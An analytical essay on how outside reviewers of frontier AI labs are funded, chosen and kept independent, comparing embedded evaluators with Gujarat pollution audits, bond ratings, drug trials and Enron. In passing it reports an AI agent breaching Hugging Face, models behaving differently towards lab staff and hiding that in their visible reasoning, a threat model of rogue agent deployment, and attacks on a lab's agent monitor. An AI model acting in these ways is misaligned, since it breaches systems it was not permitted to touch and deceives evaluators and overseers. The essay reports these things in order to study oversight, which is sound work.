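# Independent funding and institutional design for adversarial review of frontier AI labs

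## What outside reviewers examine and what makes them independent

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the boundary at models no more than a year behind the state of the art. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are the usual examples. These companies largely decide for themselves how their models should behave and how much risk is acceptable, and they publish documents explaining and defending those decisions. In adversarial review, outsiders try to find what is wrong with these documents.

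Labs already employ people to look for problems, but Brundage and colleagues give two reasons to have outsiders look too. A lab may fail to foresee what its system can do after release. Labs are also competing on capability and market share, so their safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed.

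Outside reviewers need money and access, and neither should depend on whether the lab likes their findings. Other industries have arranged this in many ways, including compulsory levies and standing inspectorates. In AI, the labs themselves have so far mostly arranged reviewers' funding and access.

### The documents

A specification is a lab's published statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's counterpart is the constitution it wrote for its model, Claude. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

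A specification is partly an aspiration. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) and citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of its Model Spec. Testing a model also cannot check every part of the Spec, because, as OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains, it includes commitments about what the company intends in training and how it will limit deployment. A critic can therefore challenge the text itself, for example by asking what a model should do when care and human agency conflict, or challenge the gap between the text and the model's behaviour. To check the promises about training, the critic would need access to the company's internal work.

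Labs also write safety frameworks, in which they state in advance which dangerous capabilities would worry them and what safeguards they would then apply. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, developed an early version of this idea, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research and development, which became disputed in 2026, is one such commitment.

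A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its behaviour and risks. METR used several as evidence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, alongside its own tests and information from inside four companies. In a risk report, which is broader, a lab estimates how much danger its models pose at a given date and argues for that estimate. Anthropic published one in August 2026, with sections on automated research and on misalignment, which is when models pursue goals their developers did not intend.

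A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thought the widespread talk in September 2026 of outsiders evaluating safety cases was premature, because companies were not yet making structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. METR's report from earlier that year gives an idea of the form, although METR wrote it as an assessor and its conclusion was only partly reassuring. METR studied the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents at a lab operate without people knowing about it or allowing it. To start one, the agents would need a motive, an opportunity and the means. METR concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. A lab arguing for safety along these lines would have to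 show that at least one of the three was missing, which would give critics a specific claim to challenge.

A "safety claim" is any assertion by a lab that a model or practice is acceptably safe, whether it appears in a system card, a risk report or a safety case. Such a claim has to be broken into its parts before anyone can judge it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader who heard only the first finding would conclude that the lab had passed without qualification.

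### How adversarial review differs from testing and auditing

An evaluation measures a model's capabilities and weaknesses. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, describes the main techniques: automated question sets, tasks in which an AI agent must find a hidden "flag" in a computer system, attempts by experts to get past a model's safeguards, and trials of how much a model helps people compared with, say, an internet search. The results may be misleading. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models adapt their behaviour to the person they believe they are talking to, and tend to answer AI lab employees more cautiously. The effects were small on average, as Krywko noted in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, but newer models no longer reveal in their visible reasoning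 that they have recognised the person, which makes the problem harder to spot.

An audit checks an organisation's records, systems and claims, usually against a standard, but frontier AI mostly lacks such standards. When Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would bring in embedded evaluators (outside reviewers who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's), it conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards existed for what they should see or how they should report. Certification goes further than an audit because the certifier vouches that the system is safe. The AI Security Institute judged the science too young for that in a text written before it changed its name in February 2025. A year and a half later, Cotra still described research on loss of control as "nascent".

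Adversarial reviewers look for faults, so they can start without a settled standard, and their work does not end in a certificate. For example, METR's *Updates* for October 2026 reports that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Those vulnerabilities are valid findings whether or not anyone has agreed on what an adequate monitoring system looks like. The method is weaker when a reviewer finds nothing, because that result shows only that this reviewer found no faults with the time and access available.

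Adversarial review overlaps with evaluation, because a critic often needs measurements to support an objection, but its purpose is different. The AI Security Institute says one benefit of outside evaluation is that the evaluator can act as a "constructive partner" to the developer. An adversarial reviewer may also help the developer, but that is not the reviewer's job.

### Who reviews the labs, and why it became urgent in autumn 2026

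Nonprofits such as METR and Transluce test models, investigate incidents and publish what they find. Consultancies have joined them more recently. Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, is to evaluate Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. Government institutes, the best known of which is Britain's, test models before and after release. Academics also take part. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies.

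Demand for all of them rose sharply after a run of accidents. From late August 2026, new cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions came to light every week or two, as Сизов (2026) recounted in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. In one, an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Until then, outsiders had often received a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no such test could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it was working to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing is still valid.

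Interest in slowing AI development also made outside review more urgent. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, Cotra wrote, and a number of researchers and industry leaders had come to think the danger of losing control of AI was serious enough to justify slowing development in general. Competitors and the public have little reason to trust a promise to slow down unless somebody can check it. In September the labs' leaders called for embedded evaluators, and companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators under a White House accord that Anthropic described in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). By mid-October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what those outsiders could publish.

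### Four questions about independence

The word "independent" covers several arrangements that need not go together. It helps to split it into four questions:

- Who pays the reviewer?
- Who chooses the reviewer?
- Who controls what the reviewer may see?
- Who controls what the reviewer may publish?

A lab can give up one of these powers and keep the other three. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and practitioners, sets terms for access, publication and payment but leaves open who chooses the evaluator. The signatories want evaluators to see what the lab's own highly privileged staff see, and would allow only time-limited redactions to what evaluators publish, for a few purposes such as security and privacy. They do not object to the lab paying, but they rule out any reward that depends on the findings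 and ask for funding that would survive an unflattering report. They ask only that each lab take in more than one evaluator, so a lab could meet every condition with reviewers it had picked itself. Brundage and colleagues do address the choice of evaluator, and propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor.

METR is more independent of AI companies in its funding than in its terms of access. It has taken no money from them and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, though it uses large amounts of free model access that the companies provide. In its pilot assessment in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. Under the terms METR disclosed, each company could withdraw for any reason until it approved the release of its information, and METR would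 not disclose the withdrawal. The companies therefore decided whether METR would review them, and for how long.

Publication was a mixed case. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier agreements. They could still redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only where it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. (In a later assessment of Anthropic, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.)

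METR depends on good working relationships with the labs, and it acknowledged that this had affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It was slow to contest redactions, and it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that it judged neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it suppressed a central finding. This pressure did not come from fees, so a rule about fees would not have removed it.

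### Capture

A reviewer is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the party it reviews or of its funder. Even without taking a bribe or writing anything false, a captured reviewer may drop a question or accept an explanation that someone with no ties to either party would have challenged.

A reviewer can depend on the lab for information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, used evidence that included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic supplied this evidence, which was far more than the public had. A reviewer in this position can test whether the lab's account is consistent, but is much less likely to notice what the lab left out. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, with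 the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level. They place the best practice of January 2026 on the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible, including the one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception.

Closer contact with lab staff would help auditors but could also weaken their independence. Chiodo told Krywko that documents are not enough and that auditors mainly need access to people. He added that auditors with a badge and a desk go to the Friday drinks, enjoy them, and end up criticising people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Some of these ties exist before evaluators start working inside a lab. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social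 ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre which also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules that bind financial auditors. That standard may be too strict for a field with so few qualified people, but the comparison shows how far the field's present norms are from those of accounting.

Future jobs are a third route. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) gives the example of an invented evaluator whom the lab offers a job at four times his salary during his evaluation. Bak-Coleman argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence, misses such pending offers, as well as recent employment and past consulting. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), gives a real example of past advisory work.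 The head of Guidelight, one of the organisations Bak-Coleman discusses, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These examples show an opportunity for influence, but not that anyone changed a finding. The usual remedy, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, is a waiting period for people moving between industry and audit work in either direction.

Funders and governments can also capture a reviewer. An evaluator that refuses the labs' money needs other funding, which may still be tied to the labs. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce received nothing from AI companies as organisations in 2025, but 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce publishes these figures, gives no funder editorial control and bars staff with a significant financial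 interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. These rules address the conflicts of individual shareholders on staff, but they do less about the organisation's own dependence on donors, since it would have to replace about a third of its income if they withdrew.

The same dependence can also expose evaluators to political pressure. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators had been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. An evaluator that wants a government's trust then has a reason to sound less alarmed than it is. A government institute is even more exposed because the government sets its budget.

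The oldest worry is that reviewers depend on their clients for future fees. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. The signatories' ban on payment that depends on findings does not solve the problem, because even when the fee for this year's report is fixed in advance and unconditional, the client still decides whether to award next year's contract.

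## How payment by the reviewed party changes findings

A reviewer who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to soften this year's report. How strong that reason is depends on how much business an honest report would cost, and on what the reviewer risks by shading, which means reporting something more favourable than the evidence supports. A reviewer who cared only about money would shade whenever

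*fall in the chance of renewal × fees at stake > chance of being caught × penalty*

In a hypothetical case, a lab pays a reviewer $5 million a year and the next contract would last three years, so $15 million is at stake. An honest but unflattering report would lower the chance of renewal by 40 percentage points, which would cost the reviewer $6 million on average. A softened report would have a 10% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the reviewer $20 million, for an average cost of $2 million. The reviewer would therefore be $4 million better off, on average, softening the report. Honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure rose above 30% or the penalty rose above $60 million, with the other figures unchanged.

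For a reviewer that doesn't charge the labs, such as METR, the value of its access to them could replace the fees in the inequality.

Under central assignment, a third party picks the reviewer and pays from a common pool, which gives the lab less influence over whether the reviewer is hired again. Suppose the lab can still lobby the third party, so that an unflattering report lowers the reviewer's chance of renewal by 5 percentage points. Reporting honestly then costs the reviewer $0.75 million on average, and shading the findings is no longer profitable. Back-checks, in which a second team repeats part of the work, raise the chance that shading is caught. If that chance were 40%, shading would cost the reviewer $8 million on average.

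Fixed terms can prevent a reviewer's findings from affecting its future fees from the lab, provided the lab can neither dismiss it before the term ends nor reappoint it afterwards. But a reviewer known for leniency may still attract other clients. A lab could also get around any of these arrangements by bribing the reviewer, although back-checks would require a larger bribe to cover the higher expected penalty.

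### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of these remedies comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under a 1996 ruling of the state's High Court, a plant that may pollute heavily must hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures its pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The court foresaw the conflict of interest, and the rules barred an audit firm from serving a plant for more than three years in a row, required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, and let the regulator strike off a firm for inaccurate reports.

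These safeguards failed. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the area, cost around 40,000 rupees. At the price plants paid, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something different. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed an audit from a private firm in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010 they put 233 of these plants, chosen at random, under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

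- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

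Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of the plants that were under the old rules. These visits let the researchers independently check the accuracy of the ordinary auditors' reports, which studies of auditing can almost never do.

The ordinary reports greatly understated pollution. For particulates from boiler stacks, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

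Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some remained. At the same group of plants, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still came out just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 of 34 in 2010). Those firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement.

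Plants under the new rules then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually spread). Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. These plants risked the most from accurate reports, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants many times over the limit. The size of the effect depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

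The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all four at once: random assignment of auditors, payment from a pool, a fee nearly double the going rate, and back-checks. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected some of them to fail alone. Without random assignment, for instance, auditors who wanted to be rehired would still gain from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid less than the measurements cost, they would still have a reason to skip them.

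There is weaker evidence on the separate effects of two parts of the reform, the accuracy bonus and the checks on auditors' readings. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although this compares one year with the next rather than two randomly chosen groups. Auditors whose readings the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they now expected checks there too. There is no comparable evidence on central assignment alone.

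The evaluation report *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a companion experiment that tested whether more frequent inspections would help. Recently retired staff of the regulator made extra inspections, which raised the average from about 1.4 to 3.1 per plant per year. The regulator then sent these plants more than twice as many legal notices, but it did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties, and in a preliminary analysis the plants' pollution did not fall significantly. Finding violations seems to change little unless a costly penalty is likely to follow. The audit reform was cheap. Back-checks cost about $180 per plant per year, and doing the audits properly added at most about $400.

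### Bond ratings

In Gujarat, three other things changed along with the payer. In bond ratings, one agency changed who paid it several years before its main rival did. Credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, once charged the investors who used the grades. They later began to charge the issuers, the companies whose bonds they graded. Moody's made this change in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

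*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued from 1971 to 1978. S&P began charging issuers four years after Moody's did. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower, but the difference disappeared once S&P charged them too. In a 2011 summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise in S&P's ratings at about a fifth of a rating category, which cut the interest on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had weaker credit, and so had more to gain from a generous rating.

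S&P may have changed other practices in 1974, though it is hard to see why those changes would have affected only the bonds with the largest conflicts of interest. A bigger problem is that Moody's ratings are an imperfect measure of credit risk, so S&P might have been too strict while investors were paying and more accurate afterwards.

Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms that had been with a rating agency for longer had better ratings than otherwise similar firms but did not default any less often. The ratings advantage was larger for firms with more reason to pressure the agency or to manipulate the information they gave it. This gives some support for limiting how long a reviewer stays with one client, although the three-year limit in Gujarat shows that such a rule can fail when the client still chooses the reviewer.

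Having someone other than the reviewed party pay does not help much if the new payer also wants a particular answer. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Some investors have to hold extra capital against bonds with poor ratings, so they benefit from a generous rating just as the issuer does. By the same reasoning, critics of AI labs have a reason to produce alarming findings if their own donors expect them.

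### Drug trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, included 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The reviewers graded the evidence as moderate for the first finding and low for the second. They had only four papers on harms, and the results were too imprecise to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

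Lundh and colleagues could not trace the difference to poor methods. The sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, and did better on blinding (keeping participants or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. A reviewer of an AI lab could likewise follow good procedure and still write a summary more favorable to the lab than the findings justify.

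Companies may fund trials of drugs that work, which could explain much of this without bias. To account for that, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested the same combination of drugs but had different funders. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker, Wyeth, funded alone, and in one of the three that had other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

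Most of that gap came from selective publication. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and the gap narrowed when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. The gap may not have disappeared. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding, though this comparison does not adjust for differences between the drugs.

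Oostrom's result matters for AI because it does not require anyone to write a dishonest report. If labs with bad results quietly withdrew from a review, as METR's pilot terms allowed, and labs with good results stayed, the published reviews would be too favourable.

### Enron, and whether reputation is enough

The most famous failure by a reviewer paid by its client comes from financial auditing. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating profits in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. The case fits the inequality, since the consulting income added to the fees at stake, but it cannot prove it. Enron became famous because the audit failed, and plenty of auditors with large consulting contracts signed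 sound accounts.

It is also unclear whether anybody at Andersen made a calculation. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in a 2002 article, which Duflo and colleagues cite, that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Congress responded to the scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a body to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea, and companies went on choosing and paying their auditors.

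Defenders of client-paid review reply that reviewers depend on their reputations. A reviewer caught shading findings for one client could lose all the others, so the penalty in the inequality should be very large. But the risk of such a penalty did not deter the people who audited Enron at Andersen. Enron's fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of around $9 billion a year, and Andersen lost nearly all of its business in 2002 (the Supreme Court overturned its conviction for obstructing justice in 2005, too late to save the firm). One explanation is that the partners who handled the Enron account had far more to gain from keeping it than the firm as a whole did.

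In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants in Gujarat had hired to audit them. Fifteen of the firms under-reported pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant margin, and the least accurate was off by 1.5 standard deviations. But a few firms were about right, and the more accurate firms seemed to earn more. A firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th. With so few firms, this difference could easily be due to chance.

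The researchers think clean plants pay extra for a trusted auditor to show the regulator that they are clean. Plants with accurate auditors did receive fewer costly penalties, even after allowing for their past pollution. If the researchers are right, reputation supports some honest reviewers, but dirty plants, where honest review matters most, hire other auditors. Even the honest part of the market looked fragile. Many of the auditors the regulator considered most reputable told the researchers that they had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

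The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, has defended the rating agencies, concluding that payment by issuers gives markets a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It pointed out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, bonds with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies could rank bonds, but not that their ratings were at the right level, since an agency that overrated every bond by the same amount would produce the same ranking. The level matters for a safety claim because knowing that one model is safer than another does not tell anyone whether either is safe enough to release.

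### How much carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues believed the underlying conflict exists in every market for outside audits, but they warned that their results might not apply to other industries. The nearest work on AI, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), compares nine auditing regimes and classes auditors picked by the audited company as "lenient for re-selection". This classification comes from the general literature on auditing, and the paper does not measure how well any of the regimes worked. Nobody has run anything like the Gujarat experiment on AI labs.

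Reviewers of frontier AI have very few potential clients. A Gujarat audit firm that lost a plant could look for another among hundreds. A reviewer that earns its income equally from four labs loses a quarter of it if one drops them, and the other three will know why. This makes the conflict of interest worse than in Gujarat. It also makes random assignment less effective, because a reviewer will soon be assigned to the same lab again, and the lab can remember the earlier review. But having few clients makes a central scheme easier to run, and the scheme wouldn't need to reassign reviewers every year. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as an AI reviewer surely would.

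Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI review. In Gujarat the auditors and the colleges measured the same substances at the same outlets with the same equipment, so a large gap between their readings meant something was wrong. No instrument measures whether Anthropic's constitution is coherent or whether the risk in a system card is really low, and two honest experts may disagree about both. Even where a measurement is possible, a second team might get a different answer because the lab has updated the model or because, as Transluce found, the model behaves differently towards people it takes to be lab employees.

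Some checks would still be possible. A second team could rerun a sample of the first team's tests on the same version of the model. Another possibility comes from a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), which Duflo and colleagues discuss in their evaluation report. An employer can test a cashier's honesty by slipping an extra $20 into the till and seeing whether the cashier reports it. An overseer could similarly plant a known fault in an AI system or its safeguards and see whether the reviewer finds and reports it. This would measure diligence on faults of that kind, but not whether the reviewer's overall judgement of risk was sound, and it would fail if the lab tipped off the reviewer.

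Back-checks also need independent people to do them. The Gujarat scheme had more willing auditors than it needed, and the colleges that did the back-checks never competed with them for audits. AI has far fewer qualified people, and they know one another. Bak-Coleman traced the links among the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum and found recurring names on their boards and staff. One METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. If one of these groups checked another's work, it would be checking friends, former colleagues and possible future employers. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues worried that the checkers might begin to collude with the auditors if the scheme ran for longer than two years.

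The penalties in AI review are also weaker. Gujarat's regulator could strike off an auditor and shut down a plant. AI reviewers mostly have no licence to lose, so the penalty for shading their findings is largely damage to their reputation, and only if someone finds out. Bond defaults eventually expose a rating agency's mistakes, but events will probably never contradict a reviewer who wrongly accepts that the risk of a catastrophe is low, because most small risks do not materialise in any given year.

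Central assignment is the remedy least affected by these difficulties, because someone other than the lab can choose the reviewer without anyone having to agree on what the right answer was. But Gujarat's auditors always worked under the threat of a back-check, so their behavior under central assignment alone is unknown.

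## Reviewers chosen by the labs or funded by donors

In late 2026, no third party assigns reviewers to AI labs. Each lab picks its own and negotiates the terms with them. Some of these reviewers charge the lab. Others take no money from labs and rely mainly on donations, so they have no fees to lose, but they still need the lab to give them access.

### The September pledges

The current arrangements grew out of promises that the labs' leaders made in September 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The open letter from AI Evaluator Forum also cites posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

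These pledges were public statements without contracts, and they left nearly all the details open. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed them but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if the labs ignored the evaluators' findings in development decisions.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft did not sign. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company agreed to build internal controls to monitor its models, set up a team to make sure the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the rest.

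The auditor's task is only to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a lab designs its monitoring to catch only the crudest misbehaviour, and the monitoring does so reliably, an auditor could truthfully report that it was operating as intended, while an adversarial reviewer would ask whether it was good enough.

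Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. Desai is right about these gaps, though she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do this work.

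The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a meeting of its independent board committee.

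The auditors are thus due a month before the standards, so some may start work before the company has settled what they are supposed to check. They have no deadline for finishing.

It is also unclear who counts as an auditor. The September text let companies "partner with" an auditor or evaluator, but the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, uses the word "hire". OpenAI says its work with outside assessors, at least one of whom takes no fee, fulfils its commitments under the accord. If the White House accepts this, a company can meet the deadline without paying anyone. A company could also meet the deadline by hiring a consultancy that depends on it for business.

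### Anthropic's evaluators

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Their job is to assess the risks of Anthropic's models and publish the results. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require some redactions. METR's donors pay for its staff.

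Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and in October was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Accenture works for a fee. Its tasks include attacking Anthropic's models to find weaknesses and assessing the models' alignment. The planned $1 billion investments are for building capacity, so they don't indicate how large the fee is.

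In October, Anthropic said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but the partners who handle the account could still have a lot to lose, as Enron's auditors did. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it set up a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to its corporate clients. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter rules out evaluators that have other significant commercial business with the lab, so Accenture would probably not qualify by that standard.

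### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

- Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months, to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of the system that monitors OpenAI's models.
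- Transluce has six weeks from early December to find out how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is to help monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's work is hard to call a review. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the work looked much like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but a reviewer that its client might one day buy has a financial interest beyond its fee and should have to disclose it.

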